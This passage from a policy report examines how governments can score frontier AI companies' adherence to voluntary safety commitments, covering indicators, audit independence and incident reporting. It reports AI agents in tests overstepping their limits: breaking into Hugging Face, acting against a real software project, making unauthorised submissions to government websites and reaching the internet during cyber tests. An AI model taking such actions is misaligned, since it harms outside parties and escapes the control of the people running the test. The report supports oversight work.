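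Percentages can also mislead when there are few releases. If signatories release eight frontier models in a quarter, one untested model lowers the share tested from 100 to 87.5 per cent. A minister might think that drop minor even if the untested model is the most capable of the eight. It would be wise to publish the list of releases with the figure.

Policy changes are the easiest of the six indicators to follow, because an evaluator only has to save each version of a company's safety policy and compare it with the next. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its policy to say that it might adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. Anyone could read that sentence long before there was a model it might apply to. Sorting changes into stronger, weaker and neutral requires judgement, so two people should do it independently and publish their disagreements. They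 should judge whether a change weakens a commitment separately from whether the company had a good reason for it. A company may sensibly drop a test that no longer detects anything, but a government should want to know if ten such changes in a year all weaken the company's commitments.

Of these indicators, open audit findings track risk best but are the hardest to see from outside. Companies have a legitimate reason to keep them secret, because a published list of unrepaired flaws would help attackers. But they could still report how many serious findings have stayed open for more than, say, 30 days, without describing any of them. This would make public a kind of number that the oil industry's tiers keep private. The auditor should report the count, because a company would be tempted to understate its own overdue repairs.

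Coverage is easy to observe, but it can mislead when every company counts equally. With connected devices, equal counting made protection look worse than it was for most buyers, because the manufacturers that lagged sold few devices. With frontier AI, it can make protection look better than it is if the most capable developer is outside the regime. An evaluator could weight each developer by its best model's score on an independent test, or report whether any developer outside the regime has a model as capable as the signatories' models were a year earlier.

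A government that can track only three of these indicators should probably choose policy changes, the ratio of testing days granted to days requested, and the auditor's count of overdue findings. It can track policy changes without anyone's permission. The other two require an agreement with the tester or the auditor, which is easiest to get while companies are eager to be seen signing.

### How companies game a number

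Companies rarely need to lie to make an indicator useless, because they can do what it counts and leave out what it was supposed to stand for. The device survey found that in 2025, 199 of the 491 manufacturers had a reporting route, but only 136 also told researchers when to expect an answer, which British law requires. Some recent adopters had put the policy in the legal pages of their websites, or where it could be found only through a search engine. Panesar and colleagues ask whether this is "tick-box compliance". The fitness company Peloton answered 11 per cent of reports within the times recommended by the platform that handles them.

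Some of this is due to neglect and some to calculation. Tefal printed the address of its policy in product manuals, but by 2025 the link no longer worked, probably because its parent company had reorganised its websites. Tile's contact file had expired almost three years earlier. An evaluator doesn't need to know the motive, because a dead link stops a researcher from reporting the flaw either way. Testing a sample of reporting channels, for example by sending a test report and timing the reply, finds both kinds of failure.

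Definitions give AI companies more room to avoid testing than device makers had. A company that wants a perfect testing record can call its next model an update. Governments can prevent this by letting an outsider decide what counts as a frontier release, for instance any model that scores above a set level on a test the company does not run. The level needs regular revision, or within a year it will cover either almost every model or none.

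Evaluators can also choose a second number that gets worse when a company games the first. Suppose a company reports fewer incidents because it has narrowed its definition of an incident. Outside testers, victims and journalists will keep finding incidents as before, so the share of known incidents that the company was first to report will fall. This check works less well for incidents that leave no trace outside the company.

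The strongest argument against using these indicators is that companies change their behavior when they are measured, and a government that publishes its indicators in advance shows companies which ones to stage. Keeping the indicators secret would be worse for a voluntary regime, because companies cannot keep promises whose terms they do not know. The evaluator can publish the indicators without disclosing which releases, findings or reporting routes it will check in detail.

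### The near misses of 2026

Three sets of incidents in mid-2026 show how differently near misses can come to light:

- In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, and in August METR published an independent account of what the agents had done.
- Also in July, an Anthropic model that the UK's AI Security Institute was testing acted against a real software project outside the test, and the institute published its investigation in October.
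- In May and August, Anthropic models under test made unauthorised submissions to US government websites, which the company discovered by reviewing transcripts and reported to officials in early October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026).

"Near miss" understates the first incident, since Hugging Face suffered a real intrusion. HSG254's wider category covers all three incidents, because a safeguard failed in each, whatever the damage.

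Chemical engineers value such events because small incidents tend to come before large ones. AIChE reasons that if minor events become more frequent, a major one may be imminent. But falls and cuts at a refinery are minor events too, and at Texas City a drop in them was not evidence about the risk of an explosion. A near miss is evidence about a disaster only if both would begin in the same way. The incidents of 2026 are therefore good evidence about whether developers can contain the models they test, but hardly any evidence about whether a criminal could use a released model to make a biological weapon. A government that worries about both needs a separate indicator for each.

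A rising incident count can also be good news, because companies that run more tests with live internet access will have more incidents, and companies that read more transcripts will find more of them. Any count should be reported with the number of test runs and the share of transcripts that staff or software reviewed. Even with those figures, it is hard to estimate the chance of a rare catastrophe from a handful of near misses.

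Reporting delay is easier to interpret than the number of reported incidents. Anthropic's report came between four and five months after the first of its government incidents and one to two months after the last ones. The government responded within days of learning about them, so almost all the lost time came before any official knew. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) covered the response by 9 October, and *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reported by 13 October that the Super Intelligence Force was telling companies to report rogue behaviour and correct it immediately.

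That delay has two parts, from the event to its discovery and from discovery to notification. A rule that starts the clock at discovery misses the first part and rewards a company for not looking. In the 2000s, English hospitals had four hours to deal with each emergency patient, and some similarly kept patients waiting in ambulances outside, where the clock had not started. Evaluators should ask for the date of the event, the date somebody at the company first saw the evidence and the date the government heard, and report both intervals. How officials can get those dates from a reluctant company is a separate problem.

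The Force's warning that it will not tolerate late notification may shorten the time between discovering an incident and reporting it. It could also lengthen the time before incidents are discovered, if companies conclude that searching harder for them brings more criticism. If a signatory runs similar tests and has disclosed no incidents, an evaluator should ask how many transcripts its staff have read.

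## Scoring whether companies keep their promises

An indicator can show a government that a regime is getting worse, but a minister who wants to confront a company needs to know which promises that company has broken. An evaluator can find out by scoring the company's adherence, which mostly involves reading documents. The scoring rules matter as much as the documents, because one choice about how to treat missing evidence can move a company's score from 13 per cent to 100. The evaluator should settle such choices before collecting any evidence.

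### The procedure

1. Split each promise into yes-or-no indicators, keeping as close as possible to the promise's own words.
2. Fix what counts as evidence and the last date on which it counts.
3. Have two people score every company on every indicator without seeing each other's answers, and record how often they agreed before they discussed the rest.
4. Send each company its draft scores with the evidence behind them, and give it a fixed time to reply.
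5. Publish the rubric (the indicators and the test for each), the scores, the evidence and the replies.
6. Repeat on fixed dates. If the rubric changes, score the old evidence again under the new one so that the trend survives.

The audit promise in the White House accord of September 2026 shows how the first two steps work, and where they get stuck:

| Indicator | Evidence for a yes | Difficulty |
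|---|---|---|
| The company hired an external auditor by 31 December 2026 | A statement naming the auditor and the contract date | None |
| The auditor is independent | A declaration of every tie between the two | The accord does not define "independent" |
| The auditor has assessed the company's controls | A signed report or summary | The accord sets no date, so a no means "not yet" |
| The company has fixed the problems found | The auditor's count of open findings | Public documents are unlikely to show it |

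An evaluator scoring companies' promises can judge whether their outside evaluators are independent by borrowing questions from the survey behind the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the non-profit Future of Life Institute grades AI developers twice a year. The survey covers the outside evaluators' financial ties, governance ties and commercial dependence on the companies. The evaluator should not add an indicator that no signatory promised, such as a danger level at which a company must hold a model back, because a signatory that lacks one has not broken its word.

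Scoring companies under the accord in January, April and July 2027 would fit the nine months the worked example allowed for finding out whether the regime is failing.

### How 16 companies scored on the 2023 promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, October 2025) is the most thorough scoring of this kind. It covers all 16 companies that signed the White House commitments of 2023. The team split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each an excerpt from the original text, and scored every company on each one, making 480 decisions. They accepted only documents that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, which excluded press reports, leaks and outside analyses. A company earned a yes if its documents were enough to show that it had done what the indicator described. Two team members scored every case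 separately, each giving a source and a quotation, and the whole team settled disagreements. The paper describes no stage at which a company could contest its score.

OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80.0), Google (76.7) and Microsoft (73.3). Apple scored lowest, at 13.3 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average in the published paper's abstract is 54 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. All 16 reported what their models can do, which they have commercial reasons to do anyway.

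Wang and colleagues report different averages in different places. The average company score is 53.3 per cent in the published paper's results section instead of 54, and 52 in the abstract on the conference website. The company scores listed in the results section average 52.5. For model weights, the average is 17 per cent in the abstract and 22.9 in the results section. Palantir accounts for this second gap. It gets all three points for weight security in the full score sheet, which Wang and colleagues include in a longer version of the paper, but the published text counts it among the 11 companies with none. With Palantir's three points, the total is 11 out of a possible 48, or 23 per cent. Without them it is eight, or 17 per cent. Neither discrepancy changes the conclusion, but readers can trace the second only because Wang and colleagues released every score.

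The scorers agreed at first on 363 of the 480 decisions, or 75.6 per cent. Wang and colleagues call that substantial. However, the final scores split almost evenly between yes and no, so two people guessing at those rates would agree about half the time. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa, the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the scorers actually reached. If each scorer said yes as often as the final sheet does, kappa is

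(0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) = 0.51

which the usual convention calls moderate. The authors trace much of the disagreement to the wording of the commitments. Even so, two scorers are far better than one. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rated six AI governance arrangements alone and calls independent raters the most important next step.

Some companies also earned points for promises that did not apply to them. Eight of the 16 make no audio or image models, yet all eight received full marks for watermarking such content. If a company has 11 points out of 30, and four of those are for watermarking that does not apply to it, removing those four indicators leaves it with 7 out of 26 and lowers its score from 37 to 27 per cent.

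### When a company publishes nothing

A "no" in the White House study can mean that the researchers found no document or found one they thought insufficient. They acknowledge that a company may have kept a promise without publishing proof, since only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly. How a scorer treats missing evidence can affect a company's score more than what the company did.

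Amazon earned 20 points out of 30, and Apple earned four. Suppose, for illustration, that all the points they missed reflect silence.

| How the scorer treats a missing document | Amazon | Apple |
|---|---|---|
| As a breach | 67% | 13% |
| As unknown | 67% to 100% | 13% to 100% |
| Left out of the count | 100% | 100% |
| As a breach where the company promised to publish, otherwise as unknown | 67% to 97% | 13% to 80% |

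Leaving a commitment out of the score when a company is silent on it is the worst choice, because a company could then get a perfect score by publishing only flattering evidence. Counting all silence as a breach gives companies a good reason to disclose more, but it also accuses them of breaches nobody has shown. On model-weight security, it may penalise a company for keeping its defences secret from thieves.

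The last row is fairer. Seven of the 30 indicators belong to the commitment on public reporting, which a company breaks by saying nothing. Amazon missed one of those seven and Apple missed six. For Amazon, the scorer would then report 20 promises kept, one broken and nine unknown. Those three counts are more useful to a minister than any percentage, because they also show how much outsiders cannot yet check.

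Entries marked "unknown" should not stay that way indefinitely. If the evaluator asks the company about one and it declines to answer, the entry should change to "refused", and a minister can raise the refusal with the company's chief executive. Finding out what the company actually does takes evidence beyond public documents.

The right of reply can also change a score. In December 2024 the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, asked signatories how they had kept their AI promises. Amazon (2025) replied that it had worked with other companies on red-teaming methods for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, among others. Wang and colleagues, whose evidence ended four weeks before that reply, had given Amazon a no for external red-teaming. A scorer who accepted the reply would raise Amazon to 21 points, or 70 per cent. But helping to design a method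 doesn't show that an outside firm tested a model, so the scorer should first ask which firm tested which model.

The request in the same correspondence set a deadline of "Monday, January 16th", but the 16th was a Thursday, so the chip designer Arm had to ask which day was meant. Amazon replied 12 days late because of staff absences. Google went through the White House commitments by number, which makes a reply much easier to score. An evaluator should send a numbered form to a named person and allow about a month.

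### The 2024 election accord

In February 2024, 27 technology companies signed an accord in Munich against deceptive AI content in that year's elections. The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) compared what they had reported with the accord's eight commitments. Companies had three chances to report: a letter from Senator Mark Warner in May 2024, an update for the accord's website that September, and the Brennan Center's own request in December. About 85 per cent gave the senator some information, but fewer than half used either of the other two. On average across the three, companies addressed 66.4 per cent of the commitments.

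The Brennan Center rated each commitment as "met", "partly met" or "not met or not reported". It gave a separate "not applicable" to companies such as Arm, which designs processors and could hardly police election content. This avoided the free points that the White House study gave for watermarking, but the centre penalised companies for not reporting as harshly as that study did. According to *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), which explains the method, 65.5 per cent of the "not met" ratings went to companies that had submitted no report at all. Anthropic answered Warner on seven commitments but left out public education, and received a "not met" for it.

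The ratings reflect the quality of a company's letter as well as its conduct. Google received "partly met" for public education based on its website update and "met" based on its reply to Warner, which gave details such as a €25 million contribution to media literacy. The centre took the best rating from the three reports and did not check whether any claim was true. It recommended that signatories pay into a common fund for independent audits, which would also keep auditors from working for the company they judge.

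The accord's title mentions only 2024, so a scorer can't assume its promises apply to later elections. Verified Voting's *Open Letter re AI Elections* (June 2026) asked companies to commit to the accord for future elections and to publish periodic transparency reports.

### Safety frameworks and the Seoul promise

Even for the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework, the adherence score is 60 per cent if only frontier safety policies count and 70 per cent if lesser documents count too. The number of signatories grew from 16 to 20 after the summit, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records additions in February 2025. Twelve of the 20 had published a frontier safety policy by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Two more had published something less. According to METR's *Frontier AI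 Safety Policies*, IBM had summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung had issued a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The remaining six had published nothing of the kind.

The signatories also promised to hold back any model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds. METR records which frameworks contain conditions for halting deployment and for halting development. Only six have both, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft, so adherence on this indicator is 30 per cent. The Future of Life Institute found that two signatories, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), still had no framework in June 2026, 16 months after the deadline.

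Three groups have assessed the frameworks themselves. METR checks only whether each of nine common elements is present. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for the French non-profit SaferAI, scored the 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. The Future of Life Institute gives its evidence to a panel of seven experts, who grade companies from A to F and weigh its 37 indicators as they see fit. Its July 2026 edition graded nine companies, none higher than C+ overall.

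Put next to the White House study, they give one company very different marks:

| Scorer | Date | What the scorer asked | Anthropic's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Evidence to December 2024 | Do its own documents show that it kept the White House promises? | 24 of 30 |
| METR | December 2025 | Does its framework contain the nine common elements? | 9 of 9 |
| Stelling and colleagues | December 2025 | How does its framework compare with practice in other dangerous industries? | 34% |
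| Future of Life Institute | Evidence to June 2026 | How good is its framework, in the experts' judgement? | B- |

These results are compatible because the scorers measured different things. Only the first measured whether companies kept their promises. The other three assessed the quality of the promises, and a company could write an excellent framework and ignore it. Silence is also easier to interpret when scoring documents than when scoring adherence. On SaferAI's scale, as Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) describes it, 0 per cent means that the framework does not mention the principle, which anyone can check by reading the framework.

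The scorers do seem to disagree about xAI. METR lists its framework among those with conditions for halting deployment, while the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release. They may have read different versions, or METR may have credited a sentence that the reviewers thought too weak to bind anyone. Outsiders cannot tell how far the institute's seven experts disagreed, because it keeps their individual grades confidential. The institute also raised the grades of companies that had no framework if they had signed safety commitments, which rewards making a promise rather than keeping it.

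Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which inspired the White House study's method, uses 100 indicators to measure what developers disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. It is a useful source of documents for a scorer, but a company can disclose a lot and still break a promise about safety.

### Promises too vague to score

The seventh White House commitment asked companies to empower their trust and safety teams, advance privacy and protect children, among other things. Wang and colleagues had to invent a test for each phrase. They counted a team as empowered if the company named it and showed that it had adequate resources or the authority to act, and only Google and Inflection passed. For children, they gave Meta the point for working with two child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents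 the detection of child abuse material. No company lost a point for contradictory conduct, so the scores favour companies that publish something over those that do not.

The companies promised to include AI systems in their bug bounty programmes, which reward outsiders who report flaws, but the promise was worded loosely. In 2024 the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman told the newsletter Transformer, for *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, that a bounty excluding many problems with models "arguably complies", and that OpenAI's programme left out problems with its models. Wang and colleagues, using evidence up to the end of that year, gave OpenAI full marks on bounties. OpenAI may have widened its programme in between, or the scorers may have read the promise differently.

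A scorer can apply both a lenient and a strict test to a vague promise. For bounties, the lenient test would accept any programme that mentions AI, and the strict one would require payment for jailbreaks. If most companies pass the first and fail the second, the problem is the wording, and the scorer should mark the promise "cannot be scored as written". The Brennan Center did something similar by judging firm wording strictly and phrases such as "this might include" more leniently.

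The published result should include the number of promises that could not be scored. If ten of a regime's 30 indicators cannot be scored, the government has found a problem in its own drafting, which it can fix without waiting to see how the companies behave.

### Companies that rewrite their own promises

Under the Seoul commitments, each company writes the framework that outsiders hold it to, and it can revise the text whenever it likes. A company that keeps eight of its ten promises scores 80 per cent. If it then deletes the two it broke, it scores 100 per cent without changing its behaviour.

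In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception to its policy that lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases a poorly safeguarded system. A conditional promise cannot be broken until its condition is met, so for now a scorer should mark this one "not yet tested". If OpenAI used the exception, it would be following its own policy, but it might be breaking the Seoul commitment, which makes no exception for rivals.

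The retreat was wider by 2026. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided their pledges to pause. Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause on its own with one to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. These four companies were among the six whose frameworks had both halting conditions in December 2025. Giving no credit for weakened pledges would lower the share from 30 per cent to 10, unless another signatory has since tightened its text.

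Overall grades can hide such a change. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave Anthropic's framework a C+ in December 2025. Seven months later the framework received a B-, although one reviewer wrote that the company's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the board. The rise may have innocent explanations, since the newer framework also provides for outside reviews of the company's risk reports and the panel had gained a member. Still, a government that followed only the grade would have missed the loss of the promise it probably cared about most, the pledge to hold back a dangerous model. Any published score should rate that pledge separately.

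A company may have a decent reason to revise, since a developer that pauses alone may only hand the lead to a less careful rival. But Stelling and colleagues found commitments that had weakened without a clear justification, and point out that without a log of changes outsiders cannot easily tell adaptation from retreat. Three rules would help:

- Judge each release against the version in force when the company began testing that model.
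- Publish a second score against the first version the company issued after signing.
- Ask for a written reason for every weakened promise, and print "none given" where there is none.

The second score will sometimes be unfair to a company that had good reasons, which is why its explanation should appear beside it.

Legal penalties could make the problem worse, because a company that can be fined for breaking its own promises has a reason to make fewer of them. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation.

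### A high score does not mean the public is safe

OpenAI scored highest in the White House study, with full marks for red-teaming. In July 2026 its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The study's evidence was 18 months old by then, so the break-in does not show that the score was wrong. But it exposed a gap in the score, because none of the 30 indicators measures whether a company can contain a model while testing it, which the companies had not promised to do in 2023.

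Stelling and colleagues provide a rough measure of how much the promises themselves leave out. They calculated that a company matching the best of the 12 frameworks on every criterion would score 54 per cent. Their benchmark may be too demanding for such a young industry, and their weights are a matter of judgement. But if the benchmark is even roughly right, a company could make and keep every strong promise that any of its peers has made and still fall well short of what people expect from an airline or a nuclear plant.

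Adherence scores can mislead a government about which companies to inspect first. The six highest scorers in the White House study were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies building the most advanced models. They averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other ten. They have the most staff to write policies and publish reports, and they build most of the models that could do serious damage. A government that inspected the lowest scorers first would start with Apple and reach the Forum's members last.

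## Getting evidence that the companies do not select

An evaluator who scores companies from public documents must mark many entries "unknown", and each company controls how many by choosing what to publish. To fill the gaps, the evaluator needs evidence that someone other than the company has chosen.

### Why self-reports get worse as a regime fails

Because a voluntary regime has no penalty for silence, companies are likely to stop reporting bad news first. A company loses little by reporting on promises it keeps, but an honest report of broken promises is embarrassing and could help someone who sues the company. If the company skipped a test because it was in a hurry, its staff also have less time to write about testing.

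Selective publication can hide most of a rise in failures, as an invented example shows. Suppose a company runs 100 safety checks a year, and 10 turn out badly in the first year. It publishes 90 per cent of the good results and 30 per cent of the bad ones, so readers see 81 good results and 3 bad ones, a failure rate of 3.6 per cent. The next year 40 checks turn out badly, and the company publishes only 10 per cent of the bad results but still 90 per cent of the good ones. Readers now see 54 good results and 4 bad ones, a failure rate of 6.9 per cent. The true failure rate has risen by 30 percentage points, but the published rate has risen by only about 3. The fall in published results from 84 to 58 is a better warning, but only for readers who know how many checks the company ran.

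A company can also leave things out by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models did, for cases in which a model had reached the internet during a cyber test. The company found three break-ins and disclosed them on 30 July. In August, it found a fourth, from January, because staff assembling transcripts for METR, an outside organization, noticed a batch that the search had missed. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

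Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, in which the company argues that the danger from its own models is low, raises a similar doubt. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company gave one of its models access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether a draft section misrepresented or omitted anything. The model described one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic deserves credit for publishing that criticism, but its own model is hardly an independent reader.

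### Europe's code on disinformation

The European Union has tried to evaluate a voluntary regime from self-reports. In October 2018 Facebook, Google, Twitter, Mozilla and several advertising bodies signed a code of practice on disinformation. Their promises included labelling political advertising, acting against fake accounts and helping researchers. Facebook, Google and Twitter reported monthly before the European elections of May 2019, and the signatories published self-assessments in October 2019.

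When the European Commission assessed the code in September 2020, it could list what the platforms had done but could not tell how well those measures had worked. The signatories had no common definitions or indicators, so nobody could compare one platform's figures with another's. They often did not break their figures down by country, and independent researchers could not get the data to check their claims.

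The Commission fixed the first problem by agreement, through a stronger code in 2022 that gave signatories common indicators and a reporting template. The EU dealt with access to data by law, through the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to open certain data to researchers. Twitter left the code in May 2023 but remained bound by the law. In December 2025 the Commission fined the company, by then called X, €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

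AI signatories could likewise agree at the start on what counts as a test, an incident and a finding. This would take little effort, and the baseline needs those definitions too. The table lists the main sources of evidence, roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Source | What a voluntary regime can secure | What needs a legal power |
|---|---|---|
| Government testing | Access to the models a company agrees to submit | Access to any model, including one in internal use only |
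| Outside audit | Auditors inside the company, on terms it accepts | Auditors the company did not choose, and the right to see every record |
| Incident reports | Prompt notice from willing companies | Notice from reluctant ones, with a penalty for silence |
| Whistleblowers | A promise not to retaliate | Protection that a court will enforce |
| Reports compelled elsewhere | Copies, if the company consents | Direct exchange of confidential filings between governments |
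| Companies that did not sign | Tests of models that anyone can download or buy | Information about models they have not released |

### What official testers can and cannot do

Government testers can run the same test on every company's model and decide for themselves when to publish. The AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models by April 2026, according to a minister's written answer (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). In a later test, Claude Mythos 5 acted against a real software project. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, and that real people and organisations were affected. The institute published its account on 4 August, eleven weeks before Anthropic published its own analysis. If Anthropic had run the test alone, it would have decided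 whether to tell the public.

A count of models tested is of little use without the number the institute asked to test. Computer Weekly reported that a Commons committee was worried in 2024 by press reports that the institute had been unable to access some models. The committee wanted the next government to name developers that did not submit their models, according to Wired-Gov. Publishing a list of requests, refusals and delays would not require legislation.

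The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, shows that access was still unresolved two and a half years later. The MPs praised the institute's work but found that, as long as cooperation is voluntary, a company can keep a new model from the testers until it is released, stay silent about incidents, and do nothing when its own assessment of a model differs from the official one. They counted ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including no statutory powers for access, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to halt deployment.

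The finding about disagreements is the most useful one for an evaluator. If the institute considers a model dangerous and the developer considers it safe, the institute can publish its view, but the developer can still release the model. An evaluator should log each such case, with both assessments, their dates and what the company did next. If the institute's view never changes a release, testing is producing knowledge but no protection. Signatories could agree to answer an adverse finding in writing before release, but only a law could force them to delay the release.

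A legal power has drawbacks too. Developers now give the institute help that a court order could not easily extract, such as engineers' time, and the committee wants to protect that cooperation. The committee also acknowledges that most leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, beyond British jurisdiction. A British power would therefore work mainly on companies that want British customers. Most of the signatories do, though a developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download has less to lose.

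### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 is the best evidence so far of how much an outside reviewer's judgement can differ from the one the public would reach alone. Anthropic had reason to expect scrutiny, because METR (2026) had found in May that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion.

In October, three METR staff members examined the August report's argument that Anthropic's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They worked only from the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate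 for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

So a member of the public could have reached the right conclusion for the wrong reason. The reason matters for early warning. Good monitoring might keep the risk low when the next model arrives, but if the low risk depends on models' limited ability, each more capable model removes some of the protection.

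METR's larger study, on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, appeared on 5 November. The public version of the August report had put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, but acknowledged that the company might plausibly have passed two overall. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Both descriptions are literally accurate, but "not yet" implies a margin that the private figures did not show.

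Readers cannot check most of this because Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR reports that Anthropic did so to keep rival developers from learning how to speed up their own work. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the evidence it was unable to discuss, but it admitted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Even full publication would have left some questions open, since much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to read it.

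Anthropic's explanation for the redactions is a fair reason not to publish the evidence, but a poor reason to withhold it from a government official who is bound to secrecy and builds no models. A voluntary regime could therefore include a rule that companies give named officials everything they cut from a published audit.

The terms of access matter as much as its depth. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review. It made no redactions and let METR publish, but outsiders would not see a review that a company had vetoed, so a series of favourable reviews under such terms would prove little. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced better terms. Six METR staff get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The company gives up its veto and can demand redactions only in categories fixed in advance, such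 as customer data and model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. An evaluator of the White House accord could reasonably treat these terms as the minimum for every signatory's audit.

Other companies have agreed to something close. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. That was a pilot, and none of the four is obliged to repeat it. In the autumn study, METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models.

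### When the audited company pays

Under the accord each company hires its own auditor, and an auditor who wants the contract renewed has a reason to be lenient. The best evidence on the size of this effect comes from a two-year experiment on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly assigned plants to two systems of pollution audit. Under the ordinary system the plant chose and paid its auditor, and auditors kept reporting emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were often above it. Under the other system the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report a plant over the limit as compliant, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

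The signatories could copy this without a law by paying into a common fund, like the one the Brennan Center proposed for the election accord, provided someone else assigns the auditors. Random assignment may be impractical for now because few firms can audit a frontier developer, but a sample of each auditor's tests could still be repeated. If the companies refuse both the fund and the repeat tests, a government that wants independent auditors will have to require them by law.

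Fees are only one form of dependence. Anthropic announced that its evaluators must hold no equity in the company and must not depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment for the autumn study, although Bot Mutiny notes that it accepted free tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of a model. METR discloses that several developers have also given it tokens for its wider research, and it needs companies to keep giving it access. Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, is a harder case, because the two companies announced a joint business group in December 2025 to sell services built on Claude. Whoever evaluates the regime should ask each auditor what it would lose if the company took offence, and publish the answer.

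Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that outsiders are ready to "audit" anything. She argues that companies do not yet make standardised claims about risk that can be cleanly verified, and that the field has no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. As with the safety self-assessments for automated vehicles, this argument counts more against certifying a company as safe than against modest checks, such as whether a test environment was isolated or whether a finding reached the board. For the larger questions, an auditor should publish as much of the evidence as possible, so that other experts can disagree with the verdict.

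### Confidential grades at Peach Bottom

Peer inspection is another option, and the accord's signatories may be drawn to it because they already plan to meet on standards. The American nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Teams that include engineers from other power companies inspect every plant, and INPO grades each one. Chief executives learn how their plants compare, but the public does not see the grades. Secrecy encourages plant staff to be candid, and experienced operators notice things that an official might miss.

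For years, INPO criticised how the owner of Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, ran its reactors, but the company's executives changed too little. On 31 March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after receiving information that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then demanded that the company change its culture, senior executives left, and the plant stayed shut for about two years.

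INPO probably made American plants safer overall, so the case is not an argument against peer review. But its inspectors had no power to close a reactor, and the regulator that did have that power acted on other information. If AI companies set up something similar, they should give the grades to a government body, in confidence if necessary. An evaluator could then publish the number of companies that had stayed in the lowest grade for more than a year, without naming them.

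### Incident reports and the people who hold them

An incident report can show that a safeguard has failed in practice, which no audit of paperwork can. But what it contains depends heavily on how hard the company looked, as Anthropic's missed transcripts show. A government can partly check a report, with little effort, by asking the victims. Anthropic notified the organisations its models had broken into, so each of them holds evidence that the company cannot take back. Signatories could promise to send a government body a copy of every such notice on the day they issue it.

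Aviation has a better model for reporting near misses that hurt nobody outside the company than an open-ended request for candour. Since 1976 American pilots and air traffic controllers have sent confidential reports of their mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. An AI regime could also send near-miss reports to a body that does not enforce rules, such as AISI. However, the aviation scheme works partly because pilots want to avoid a penalty, which companies under a voluntary regime do not face.

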